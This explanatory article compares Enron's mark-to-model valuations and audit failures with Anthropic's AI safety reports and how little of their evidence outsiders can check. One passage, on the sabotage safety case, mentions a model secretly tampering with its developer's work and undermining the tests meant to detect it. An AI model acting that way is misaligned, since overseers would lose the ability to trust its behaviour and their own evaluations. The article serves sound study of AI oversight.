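# Marking to model when no market exists: Enron's own valuations and AI developers' safety reports

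## What does marking to model mean, and what resembles it in AI safety reports?

Marking to model means reporting an asset at a value calculated from one's own assumptions because the asset has no market price. The practice is legal and ordinary in financial reporting. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in late 2001, used it among other methods to report profits that never materialized.

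Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish somewhat similar figures. They report whether their models have dangerous abilities and how large a risk of catastrophe those models pose, and often nobody outside the company has the model, the data or the test needed to reproduce the result. This puts them in a similar position to a firm that marks to model, but it doesn't imply that they are dishonest. Plenty of firms mark to model in good faith, and the comparison is not an accusation of fraud against any AI developer.

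### Cost, market and model

Under historical cost accounting, a company records an asset at what it paid and, if the asset has a finite life, writes that cost off over its life. Nineteenth-century balance sheets used various methods (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007, *Fair value in financial reporting*), but historical cost became the dominant convention in Britain, the United States and many other countries. Its great merit is that anyone with the invoice can check the figure, but that figure may be based on a price paid thirty years ago.

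Marking to market means reporting an asset at its current market price and counting changes in that price as profit or loss. If a firm buys a share at $50 and it trades at $80 on the last day of the year, the firm reports a profit of $30, whether or not it sells. Gwilliam and Jackson point out that this removes, at least in theory, managers' discretion over when to recognise a gain or a loss. Under historical cost accounting, managers can choose which year a gain or loss is reported in by choosing when to sell.

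Many assets have no market price. To report a current value for them, a firm has to estimate it with a model, which is called marking to model. Managers choose the assumptions, so they regain, in another form, the discretion that market prices took away.

Both methods aim at what accountants call "fair value". The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, which companies follow in most countries outside the United States, defines fair value as the price that a seller would receive for the asset in an orderly sale on the day of measurement, whether or not the owner intends to sell. Where no market exists, the model value must still be an estimate of that price, based on the assumptions that buyers and sellers would use.

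The standard ranks the inputs to these estimates in three levels, a scheme that American rule-makers adopted in 2006:

- **Level 1** inputs are quoted prices, without adjustment, for identical assets in an active market. The closing price of a share on the London Stock Exchange is one.
- **Level 2** inputs are other data that outsiders can observe. A firm might value its office building from the price per square metre in recent sales of similar buildings nearby.
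- **Level 3** inputs are unobservable. A firm might value one of its own divisions from its own forecast of the division's cash flows. Laux and Leuz (2009), in *The Crisis of Fair Value Accounting*, note that "mark to model" is the common name for valuation at this level.

A valuation's level depends on its inputs, not on how sophisticated the calculation is. If a firm values a three-year share option with a formula, the result is level 2 when it takes the expected swings in the share price from traded options, but level 3 when it takes them from the share's past behaviour. If the firm buys a price from a third party, the level still depends on the inputs that the third party used. When a valuation mixes inputs from several levels, the lowest-ranked input that is significant to the result sets the level of the whole.

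### One contract, worked through

Suppose a firm signs a contract that will earn it $10m at the end of each year for 20 years, and pays nothing to enter it. The payments add up to $200m, but money that arrives in twenty years is worth less than money today, so the firm discounts each payment by the number of years it must wait. At a discount rate of 8% the first payment is worth $9.26m now and the last only $2.15m. The sum of all twenty follows from a standard formula:

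value = $10m × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 = $98.2m

At 12% the same formula values the same contract at $74.7m, which is $23.5m less than at 8%. Part of any such rate compensates for bearing risk, and under the IFRS Foundation's standard a firm must allow for risk wherever a buyer would, even if the right allowance is hard to find. But for a contract that no one trades, there may be no observable rate to show whether 8% or 12% is right.

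Suppose next that the market quotes prices for whatever the contract delivers, but only five years ahead. The first five payments are worth $39.9m when discounted at 8%, and the quoted prices support that value. The other $58.3m, or 59% of the total, rests on the firm's own forecast of years six to twenty. For a contract with a fixed term, a level 2 input must be observable for substantially the full term. The standard gives the example of a ten-year interest-rate swap with rates observable for nine years, which can qualify if the tenth year hardly affects the value. Five years out of twenty is far short of the full term, so the whole $98.2m is a level 3 value, including the $39.9m that outsiders could check.

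If the firm's analysts become more optimistic and raise their forecast for the later years by a fifth, from $10m a year to $12m, the contract's value rises by about $11.7m. No customer has paid anything, and the earliest cash that could confirm the forecast is six years away. If the firm reports the contract's full value on signing, which accountants call a day-one profit, it reports about $109.8m instead of $98.2m. Under historical cost, it would report $10m in the first year, and the analysts' optimism would not affect the accounts until year six.

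Current rules allow such a profit only in some cases. A firm that measures a contract at fair value books any gap between that value and the price it paid as an immediate gain or loss, unless another standard provides otherwise. But if the price paid was the fair value, the firm must calibrate its model to reproduce that price on the first day. If that price was zero, the model's value would also have to start at zero, and the $98.2m would disappear from the firm's opening accounts. Whether the firm can book the profit therefore depends largely on whether it may treat the price it paid as below fair value.

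### The case for values that nobody can check

Rule-makers permit level 3 values because the alternative is often worse. If prices had collapsed in the second year of the contract and turned it into a heavy loss, an honestly updated model value would have shown the loss at once, while historical cost accounts could have omitted it for some time. Proponents of fair value, as Laux and Leuz summarise them, argue that it gives investors timely information and encourages prompt corrective action.

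Historical cost accounting can also be manipulated. Managers can sell the assets that have gained value, book the profit, and leave those that have lost value on the balance sheet at cost. Old figures may not keep investors calm, either. Laux and Leuz suggest that investors who know of a problem but see no current values may assume the worst. They accuse critics who compare fair value with an imaginary perfect system of committing an accounting version of the "Nirvana fallacy".

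Model values are timelier but less reliable. Gwilliam and Jackson describe the conventional contrast between historical cost, which is reliable but may be irrelevant, and current values, which are more relevant but less reliable. They find the case for fair value persuasive where markets are deep enough to support the valuations, so their reasoning offers little support for level 3 values. Laux and Leuz are broadly sympathetic to fair value but concede that giving managers flexibility makes manipulation possible. Judging from how firms have valued loans and goodwill, they think this danger should not be underestimated. The argument for model values seems sound, but it assumes that the firm will lower its valuations as readily as it raises them.

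### The vocabulary of AI safety reports

AI developers have their own terms for what they report. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses most of them, and its 2026 documents provide examples.

A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes two long tasks in which the model had to plan how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

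**Elicitation** is the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to badly underestimate its models.

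A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of these weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. In September 2026 the company treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold but not the higher one.

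Earlier versions of the policy, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain, paired each level of capability with the protections required to keep risk acceptable. The present version instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This comes close to asking for a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an argument of this shape about sabotage, meaning the possibility that a model secretly tampers with the work of the organisation using it. The company defends four claims in turn:

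1. Experience with earlier models and with the training process gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Tests of the model's behaviour found none.
3. The model was not capable of undermining those tests.
4. Its capacity for hidden reasoning and for long independent tasks was limited.

If the third claim fails, the second becomes much weaker, and a structured argument makes this kind of dependence explicit.

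A **system card** is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A **risk report** is a periodic document in which the developer makes its case for how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It states its conclusions in words, which in February ranged from "very low" for automated research to low, "but with substantial uncertainty", for novel weapons. By August the company had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts draft these reports, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them.

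**Redaction** is a company's removal of material from a published report about itself. Anthropic said it cut some passages from its April 2026 risk report because they could have helped people misuse the models, and others because they were commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing them. Technical staff could read the full text, and the company promised to give some external reviewers access to it.

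### What an outsider can repeat

Anyone with access to a released model can run a public test on it and compare the score with the developer's, but this check rarely works for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house. Several of its biology scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Customers cannot get that version. Other tests use confidential material because a model may have seen published questions in training. Some models never reach the public, such as the internal "Model 2" that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model.

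*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Such material seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. METR, an independent evaluator, had evidence that ordinary readers lack when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It drew on an internal review of the report, results from the company's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, details of a staff survey, and five passages that the public version leaves out.

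One can sort developers' results by analogy with the three fair value levels. This sorting is this reference's own, and neither accountants nor AI developers use it.

| Level | Input to a fair value | Counterpart in a safety report | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price for an identical asset | Score on a public test of a released model | Anyone with access to the model |
| 2 | Observable data on similar assets | In-house measure with a close public relative | Outsiders, approximately |
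| 3 | The firm's own estimates | Judgement from unreleased models, internal data or confidential tests | The developer and those it admits |

Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard academic questions, belongs in the first row. So do many other general tests in Anthropic's system card, though few of them have much to do with danger. The second row includes the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its version, with a margin from 158.20 to 169.00. An outsider can check whether the public index gives a similar result but cannot recompute Anthropic's figure. Because the two versions are easy to confuse, Anthropic revised the wording of its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a day after issuing it, to distinguish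 them.

The third row is the judgement on whether AI can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI were dramatically speeding up progress. In September, its most important evidence on replacement was its own staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1. It judged speed partly from internal measures, many of them redacted, which it said showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

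Some results are harder to classify. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's attempts at designing RNA sequences and compared them with those of 57 human participants. The sequences are unpublished, so the public cannot repeat the test, and the accounting treatment of third-party prices would make this a level 3 result. That seems a little harsh, because the grade came from Dyno rather than the developer.

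The rule about the lowest significant input carries over more easily. An overall rating of "low" may draw on dozens of scores that anyone could reproduce, but if it would change with different staff impressions or a different value for a redacted measurement, the whole rating is level 3. The evidence on automated research has been moving toward that level. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of the fixed tasks that Anthropic once used to assess this capability, and the company no longer gives those tasks significant weight. Anthropic had already written in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its position resembles that of the firm whose contract outlasts the quoted prices, except that the share of Anthropic's evidence comparable to quoted prices keeps shrinking.

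A level 3 number may still be accurate. The firm with the 20-year contract may understand years six to twenty better than any trader does, and a developer's staff have used their model in ways that no outsider has. Random errors would be tolerable, and they would tend to cancel out over many reports. Errors that leaned one way would be more serious, so it matters whether a number that only its reporter can produce goes wrong in predictable ways.

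## How did Enron turn its own estimates into reported profit?

Enron started in 1985 as a gas pipeline company and moved into trading as the United States deregulated its energy markets. On 11 June 1991 it wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about a new trading subsidiary, Enron Gas Services. Jeffrey Skilling, later Enron's chief executive, ran the subsidiary and wanted it to mark its gas contracts to market. Conventional accounting would have spread the profit on a supply contract over the contract's life. Marking to market would let the subsidiary book a profit on the day it signed the contract, then revalue the contract every quarter.

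Few companies outside finance did this. Enron argued that its subsidiary was really a commodity trader and enclosed supporting letters from the accounting firm Ernst & Young and its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. *Financial Oversight of Enron*, an October 2002 staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, describes the correspondence that followed. SEC staff suggested that Enron publish the new figures alongside its traditional accounts until it better understood how reliable they were. Enron resisted, saying that it would calculate earnings from "known spreads and balanced positions" and that the results would not depend much on subjective elements.

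On 30 January 1992 the SEC's chief accountant, Walter Schuetze, replied that his office would not object to the change from the start of that year. His letter relied on Enron's assurances that it would use market prices where they existed, and otherwise a model based on objective data such as actual bid and asked prices. Enron had in effect promised to stay within levels 1 and 2 of the fair value ranking, which did not yet exist. SEC staff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that their decision was influenced by the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, when lenders had kept ruined investments on their books at original cost.

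Twelve days after the reply, Enron told the SEC that it would adopt the method from the beginning of 1991, a year earlier than the SEC had agreed, and that the effect on 1991 earnings was not material. The SEC apparently did not answer. A 2002 press account, which relied on unnamed former employees, disputed Enron's claim about earnings, saying that two large gas contracts signed late in 1991 had raised them significantly.

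Enron and its later investigators used "mark to market" even for values that came from a model. Short, standard gas contracts had a price on the New York Mercantile Exchange, but long or complicated ones usually didn't, so Enron modelled their value from assumptions about future gas prices, interest rates and the pace of deregulation. CFO's *Enron's Derivative Accounting Legacy* (2005) recounts critics' objections that the company could book a gain at the start of a deal from the spread between bid and ask prices, and could take the value from its own pricing models instead of a quoted price.

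### From gas contracts to a third of the balance sheet

The SEC's letter concerned natural gas. By the end of 2000 Enron had extended the method to electricity, coal, pulp and paper, and some commodities unrelated to energy, as well as to its "merchant investments", which were stakes in energy and technology businesses. Gwilliam and Jackson, whose case study draws on the bankruptcy examiners' reports, found no sign that Enron consulted the SEC again. At the end of that year Enron was using the method to value $22.8bn of its $65.5bn of assets, or about 35%, and $19.9bn of its liabilities.

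Some of this growth was proper, because from 1998 American accounting rules required the method for energy trading contracts that met certain criteria. Enron had a weaker case for its treatment of merchant investments, which it justified by comparing itself to a venture capital fund. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, called that position "aggressive".

Readers of the annual accounts could see that Enron used fair values widely, but not how much of its profit depended on them or how subjective many were. The notes described the prices behind the trading values only as management's "best estimate". Unrealised trading gains, profits that Enron expected to earn in later years, made up more than half of its reported pre-tax profit of $1.41bn for 2000. A former manager of trading software claimed that "when we marked to market, we were truly controlling our revenue".

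The pressure to inflate estimates was probably greatest at Enron Energy Services, which sold long-term energy contracts to large commercial customers. A former employee told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that staff earned bonuses on the full modelled value of the deals they completed. Other former employees told the press that the models understated energy prices in a contract's later years and overstated the savings from energy efficiency. Many of these assumptions proved wrong as the contracts matured. By spring 2001 the unit apparently faced significant losses, which Enron hid by moving the unit's commodity risk business into the much larger wholesale division. After the bankruptcy, Enron got permission to abandon 700 of the unit's contracts as "burdensome to the estate".

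Booking profit early also made growth harder to sustain. A firm that books the $98.2m value of a 20-year contract on signing has only about $8m to report from it the next year, as the discount unwinds. To match its first-year profit, it must sign another contract almost as large. *Forbes* warned in May 1993 that because Enron brought its income forward, it would need a growing number of new deals just to keep profits level.

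### Blockbuster

In July 2000 Enron announced a 20-year exclusive agreement with Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, to deliver films on demand. Enron did not have the technology to do this commercially, and Blockbuster did not hold the rights to the films. Andersen nevertheless appraised the contract at $120m to $150m. It assumed how far the service would penetrate the market, estimated the resulting cash flows, and discounted them at 31% to 34%.

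Such rates were cautious in the sense that they sharply reduced the value of forecast income. A level income of roughly $40m a year for 20 years would make a contract worth about $127m at 31%, compared with about $390m at 8%. But a high discount rate isn't evidence that the customers will exist, and here there was no service for anyone to buy.

Enron then used the appraisal to report income. One of its subsidiaries sold a 45% interest in the contract for $57m to a special purpose entity, a separate legal shell funded mostly by borrowing. Accounting rules allowed Enron to leave such an entity out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled it and contributed capital equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron booked $53m of earnings and $57m of operating cash flow from the sale.

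Enron also signed a total return swap, which passes the gains and losses on an asset from one party to another. The swap entitled Enron to all future proceeds from the interest it had just sold. In deals of this type, it normally also remained obliged to meet the entity's financing needs. Enron therefore still held the Blockbuster venture in substance, although its accounts now showed a sale.

In March 2001 the agreement with Blockbuster ended. Enron announced that it would start talks about delivering films, games, television and music over its network. Based on this announcement, it raised the value of the swap by $58m. It then "sold" the swap to another special purpose entity and booked a further $58m of both income and cash flow. No contracts followed, and by late summer Enron had decided to close the business.

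Over two quarters Enron reported $111m of gains and $115m of operating cash flow from an asset that proved worthless. Batson accepted that a venture capitalist might find Andersen's analysis informative when weighing a speculative investment, but he questioned whether a public company should count such a number as current income. The first valuation could perhaps be excused as a bad forecast of an uncertain business, but the second is harder to excuse because Enron raised the value after losing the only contract that supported it.

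### Cuiabá and Eli Lilly

Enron owned 65% of a company building a power station at Cuiabá, Brazil, and an Enron subsidiary had a contract to supply the station with gas. While Enron controlled the power company, it had to include the company in its accounts and could not mark the gas contract to market. In September 1999 Enron sold a 13% stake in the company for about $11.3m to LJM1, a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed. LJM1 received the right to appoint one of the company's four directors but never used it.

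Enron now argued that it no longer controlled the power company. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the inquiry that Enron's board commissioned, found that the sale let Enron book $65m of income from the gas contract in the second half of 1999. Another $19m followed in the next two quarters. Neither the power station nor its gas pipeline was finished. In August 2001 Enron bought the stake back for $14.4m, although technical and environmental problems had probably made it worth much less than LJM1 had paid.

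Enron seems to have booked the $65m as the discounted value of its interest in the supply contract, but Gwilliam and Jackson could not establish the details, or why the amounts shrank from quarter to quarter. The income depended on both a model and a sale to a friendly buyer that allowed Enron to use it.

The valuation of the Eli Lilly deal of February 2001 depended more heavily on the discount rate. Enron agreed to manage energy at the drug maker's plants in Indiana for 15 years, under a contract with a headline value of $1.3bn. KPMG Consulting valued Enron's interest at $39.7m by estimating the energy savings and discounting them at 8.25% to 8.5%. A moderately creditworthy company could borrow at roughly those rates, which might have suited a fixed debt, but nobody knew what the savings would be. If the savings were the same each year, a rate of 15% would have cut the value to about $28m.

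Enron transferred the interest to another off-balance-sheet structure for $38m and again kept the risks and rewards through a swap. The transfer produced $38m of the $40m of income before interest and tax that Enron's energy services segment reported for that quarter.

### Gains in, losses out

The argument for fair-value accounting depends on companies promptly reporting both gains and losses. Enron reported its gains promptly but worked hard to avoid reporting its losses.

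The simplest example is the JEDI fund, an investment partnership half owned by Enron. JEDI carried its investments at fair value, and Enron reported its share of any change as its own income. JEDI's investments included 12 million Enron shares, so a rise in Enron's share price increased Enron's profit. Accounting rules generally forbid a company to report gains on its own shares as income, but Enron recorded $126m of them in the first quarter of 2000 alone.

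A year later the shares fell, and Enron left its part of the loss, about $90m, out of its accounts. Its accountants said that Andersen had told them to ignore decreases because Enron was no longer recording increases. Powers and colleagues could not reconcile this advice with the gains that Enron had already booked. Valuation was not the problem, since Enron's share price was public.

Enron's technology investments created a larger problem. In 1998 it paid $10m for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Rhythms then listed on the stock market, and by June 1999 the shares were worth $260m. Enron reported them at that value, although its agreement barred it from selling until November. It eventually sold them for about $50m, five times what it had paid, but because it had already counted the rise to $260m as profit, it faced a loss when the price fell. It tried to protect the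 gain through a deal with LJM1, and then made similar deals on a larger scale.

The Raptors were four special purpose entities that Enron created in 2000 with LJM2, another of Fastow's partnerships. Skilling had wanted to protect the value of the merchant investments, which were often too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge with an outsider. Raptor I worked as follows:

1. Enron contributed its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537m, at a discount of 35%. LJM2 put in $30m.
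2. Enron paid the Raptor $41m for an option on Enron stock, and the Raptor passed $41m on to LJM2. Fastow's partnership thus recovered its investment with a profit before any hedging began.
3. The Raptor promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain investments. When one of them fell, Enron recorded the loss, but also an equal gain from the Raptor's promise.
4. The Raptor had little except Enron's own stock with which to keep that promise.

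As Powers and colleagues put it, "Enron was hedging risk with itself." The arrangement could work on paper only while Enron's share price held up. It also gave Enron some freedom to choose the dates of its deals. In mid-September 2000 Enron agreed a hedge on shares in Avici Systems, a technology company, and dated the deal 3 August, when the stock traded at its all-time high of $162.50. By September the stock had fallen to about $95, so the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75m of losses.

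An in-house lawyer, Stuart Zisman, wrote that month that most of the investments going into the structure were bad ones. He worried that people might think Enron was cooking its books to avoid the drag on earnings that fair value accounting would otherwise cause. Zisman later told senior colleagues that he did not know whether Enron had picked only bad assets, and they believed that it had not. An internal deal sheet, the Department of Justice's trial exhibit *Benefits to Enron Summary*, lists the primary benefit as "Protection of earnings on volatile assets" and puts the indirect effect on earnings at $443m.

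In late 2000 both the investments and Enron's shares fell, so the Raptors owed more and had less to pay with. By March 2001 they were $504m short. Enron linked the four Raptors, promised them more stock, and recorded a loss of only $36.6m. It closed them in September at a cost of $710m before tax. The public learned of the charge on 16 October, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Over five quarters the Raptors kept almost $1bn of investment losses out of Enron's earnings. Without income from the Raptors, Enron's pre-tax earnings for the period would have been $429m instead of $1.5bn, excluding the final charge. In the last quarter of 2000 Enron would have reported a loss of $176m instead of a profit of $286m.

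### Where the cash came from

Profit from revaluing a contract brings in no cash. Investors and rating agencies compare a company's earnings with its cash flow, and a persistent gap suggests that the earnings are weak. Analysts had noticed this at Enron. In June 1999, one at JP Morgan wrote that the Sutton Bridge power plant, which was only then about to start operating, had contributed to profits in 1997.

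Sales to special purpose entities closed part of the gap, because Enron could report the proceeds as operating cash. But its largest source of such cash was a kind of disguised loan called a prepay. Suppose a bank gives a special purpose entity $100m, and the entity pays this to Enron for gas that Enron will deliver in a year. At the same time, Enron promises to pay the bank a fixed $107m in a year, and the bank promises to pay Enron whatever the gas is then worth.

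If the gas turns out to be worth $90m, Enron delivers the gas, receives $90m from the bank and pays the bank $107m. If it is worth $130m, Enron delivers the gas, receives $130m and still pays $107m. The entity passes the gas or its value on to the bank, so the gas price doesn't affect anyone's net gain or loss, and Enron has borrowed $100m at 7%.

Each contract on its own looked like a commodity trade, so Enron counted the $100m as cash from its operations and hid the debt. Between 1992 and 2001 it raised at least $8.6bn this way, as Gwilliam and Jackson report from the examiner's findings, and it still owed more than $5bn in June 2001. Fastow saw the prepays as a way to bring cash forward to match earnings. An Enron officer who had set up two of them thought the size of each depended on the cash flow Enron wanted to show the rating agencies.

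Disguised borrowing is the clearest link between Enron's optimistic valuations and its debts. It could make a modelled profit look like cash received from customers, but Enron had to repay the loans whether or not the profit ever came in.

### The restatement for 2000

Batson's second report recalculated Enron's accounts for 2000, the last full year it published. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

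| | Net income | Funds flow from operations | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Enron reported | 979.0 | 3,010.0 | 10,229.0 |
| "Sales" of assets to special purpose entities | −351.6 | −1,158.3 | +1,353.4 |
| Tax transactions | −269.1 | −60.6 | 0 |
| Hedges without economic substance | −345.7 | 0 | −150.0 |
| Share trusts left out of the accounts | +29.7 | −418.0 | +4,871.0 |
| Debt shown as minority interests | 0 | 0 | +1,740.0 |
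| Prepays | 0 | −1,527.0 | +4,016.3 |
| **After adjustment** | **42.3** | **−153.9** | **22,059.7** |

Net income falls by 96%, debt more than doubles, and an apparent inflow of $3bn from operations becomes a small outflow. The Raptors earned Enron $532m before tax in 2000. Tax at 35% would reduce that to almost exactly the amount on the line for hedges, so that line presumably consists of the Raptors.

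### How much was due to marking to model?

In the popular account, Enron's fraud began when executives inflated the value of its contracts. *Charles Lee*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about an accounting scholar's doubts over fair value, describes Enron as a notorious case of fair value accounting used as a tool of corporate fraud. It says top executives used level 3 values to inflate energy contracts over the objections of Sherron Watkins, who later became the best-known whistleblower in the case.

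The restatement gives this account little support. It removes false sales, false hedges and tax schemes and adds back hidden debt, but it has no line for inflated model values. Batson did not criticise the use of mark-to-market accounting for ordinary trading. He wrote that, used properly, it arguably gives more relevant and reliable information than historical cost. Experts consulted by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs raised no general objection either, although the committee's staff concluded that Enron had at least overestimated, and very possibly manipulated, the value of the energy contracts it marked to market.

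But the missing line is weak evidence that the values were sound, because Batson hired no valuation experts and did not otherwise try to determine whether Enron had valued these assets properly. Even when defending the method, he first set aside "valuation abuses". His figure of $42m therefore uses the trading profits as Enron reported them. If the $22.8bn of assets at fair value were too high by just 1%, and the matching liabilities were right, the overstatement would be $228m before tax, several times the restated income. Since Enron had offsetting contracts on both sides, some errors would have cancelled out, but nobody knows how many.

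The line is also missing partly because of how the restatement classifies income. The Blockbuster income came from a "sale" to a special purpose entity, so the restatement presumably removes it under that heading. An examiner who has decided that no real sale took place doesn't need to check whether the price was right. The $351.6m therefore probably includes some inflated model values, but the table doesn't show how much of it they account for.

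In a 2006 article for *The CPA Journal*, Robert Haldeman compared the assets in Enron's accounts for 2000 with those available in the bankruptcy, and concluded from the shortfall that the trading values must have been wrong. Gwilliam and Jackson find this indicative but note that Haldeman gives no specific examples and that other factors may have intervened. The second objection seems strong. A trading book usually loses value when its owner fails, because trading partners demand cash or walk away, so the shortfall can't show what the contracts were worth a year earlier.

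Benston (2006), in *Fair-value accounting*, largely blames Enron's collapse on the misuse of fair value. He judges Enron's valuations against the three-level ranking, which emphasizes the firm's own estimates. *TRACKS*, a review article on Enron's accounting, takes the opposite view. It argues that Enron misused historical cost as well as fair value, and it rejects the criticism of marking to model that followed the collapse.

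The amounts support a view between these positions. The known gains from doubtful models were small compared with the total. In 2000, Blockbuster and Cuiabá together added about $72m before tax, while Batson subtracted $937m from net income. The Raptors were a much larger item, but several of the investments they protected, such as Avici, had quoted prices. Anyone who followed the stock market could see these investments' losses, and a better model would not have kept them in Enron's accounts.

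Benston's case is stronger as a claim about motive. If Enron had held its technology shares at cost, it would not have reported the gains of 1999, and it would have had no loss to report until the price fell below what it had paid. It would have had much less reason to set up the Raptors, and would have needed less cash to match profits it had reported early. Gwilliam and Jackson similarly describe Enron's valuation method as partly an ingredient of its financial engineering and partly a cause of it.

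That explanation covers less of the debt. The share trusts and minority interests make up $6.6bn of the $11.8bn that Batson added, and a company can hide borrowing in such vehicles whatever accounting convention it uses. Enron also had bad investments to hide, apart from its models. An analyst told Congress that by 2000, failed attempts to diversify had left it with $10bn to $15bn of assets that were "mostly dead in the water".

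Marking to model explains how Enron could report profits so early and partly explains why it later needed sham sales and loans, but it does not directly explain most of the overstatement that Batson documented. Its full share of the overstatement could be much larger, because more than half of Enron's pre-tax profit for 2000 was unrealised trading gains, and the most thorough investigation of the company's accounts did not examine how those gains were valued.

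## Why did Enron's outside checks fail, and what rules followed?

Outside firms helped value Enron's most disputed deals. Arthur Andersen valued the Blockbuster contract, KPMG Consulting valued the Eli Lilly deal, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) declared the values in the Rhythms hedge fair. Gwilliam and Jackson point out that, apart from routine trading, most of Enron's significant valuations were supported by an outside opinion. Enron also had an annual audit and a board audit committee that included two trained accountants, and it had to file its accounts with the SEC.

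Gwilliam and Jackson caution that a valuation can turn out wrong and still have been reasonable when the valuer made it, because a single figure stands for a range of possible outcomes. The fact that the Blockbuster venture turned out to be worthless therefore proves little against Andersen. How the outsiders reached their opinions and what they did with their doubts are better evidence.

### Arthur Andersen's three jobs

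Andersen audited Enron, sold it advice and, in the Blockbuster case, supplied the valuation. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52m, of which $25m was for the audit and $27m for consulting. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) gives a lower total of $47.9m for that year, up from $26.5m in 1998. Enron was by far Andersen's largest client. Between 1989 and 2000 at least 86 Andersen accountants left to work at Enron, and some became key executives in accounting and treasury.

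Andersen helped Enron carry out each of the six accounting techniques that Batson blames for the misleading accounts, and it approved the results as auditor. Any Andersen auditor who doubted the price of the Blockbuster sale would have had to doubt Andersen's own appraisal.

Andersen's staff saw much of the danger. In July 2002, the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the firm had put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen appeared to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

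For that meeting, Andersen had calculated how much mark-to-market and fair value accounting had affected Enron's income in 1999 and 2000, a figure investors did not have. Andersen met Enron's audit committee a week later but, Batson found, did not share the analysis. A draft slide had described the accounting judgements behind Enron's structured deals as "extreme", but the version the committee saw described them as "significant". David Duncan, the partner in charge, may have said "extreme" aloud, judging by his typed notes.

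Investigators disagree about how much the directors knew. The U.S. Senate subcommittee concluded that they had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. At a 90-minute meeting in London in February 1999, Andersen gave the audit committee a page that marked every listed accounting issue with at least one "H", for high risk. Duncan wrote in his notes for the talk that Andersen was on board with all of these practices, "but many push limits". No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, did not recall hearing the phrase "push limits". He testified that when the committee asked Andersen in private how it felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort."

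Batson puts more of the blame on Andersen for failing to explain how these practices affected the accounts. The two findings seem compatible. Andersen ranked the risks for the directors without giving them the amounts, while telling them that it supported the company's positions. A director couldn't tell from an "H" beside an item whether that item supplied 1% of the year's profit or half. But a director could have asked for the amounts, and apparently none did.

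Andersen also gave way over the prepays, the disguised loans that supplied all of Enron's $1.2bn of operating cash flow in 1999. Before both the 1999 and 2000 accounts, it suggested that Enron disclose the prepays' effect, as another client, Aquila Energy, had done in a filing. Enron's managers refused. Andersen then decided that the accounts would not be materially misleading without the disclosure, and did not raise the question with the audit committee.

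Enron also deceived its auditor, Andersen. Outside investors were supposed to put money at risk in several special purpose entities, but Enron's officers had guaranteed that money in side agreements. Andersen's accountants said they would have rejected the deals if they had known. Batson accepts that the officers deceived them, but he found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Andersen overlooked obvious risks and was negligent. Like all his conclusions, this is about what a court could find, and is not a judgment. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

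### Opinions that started from Enron's answer

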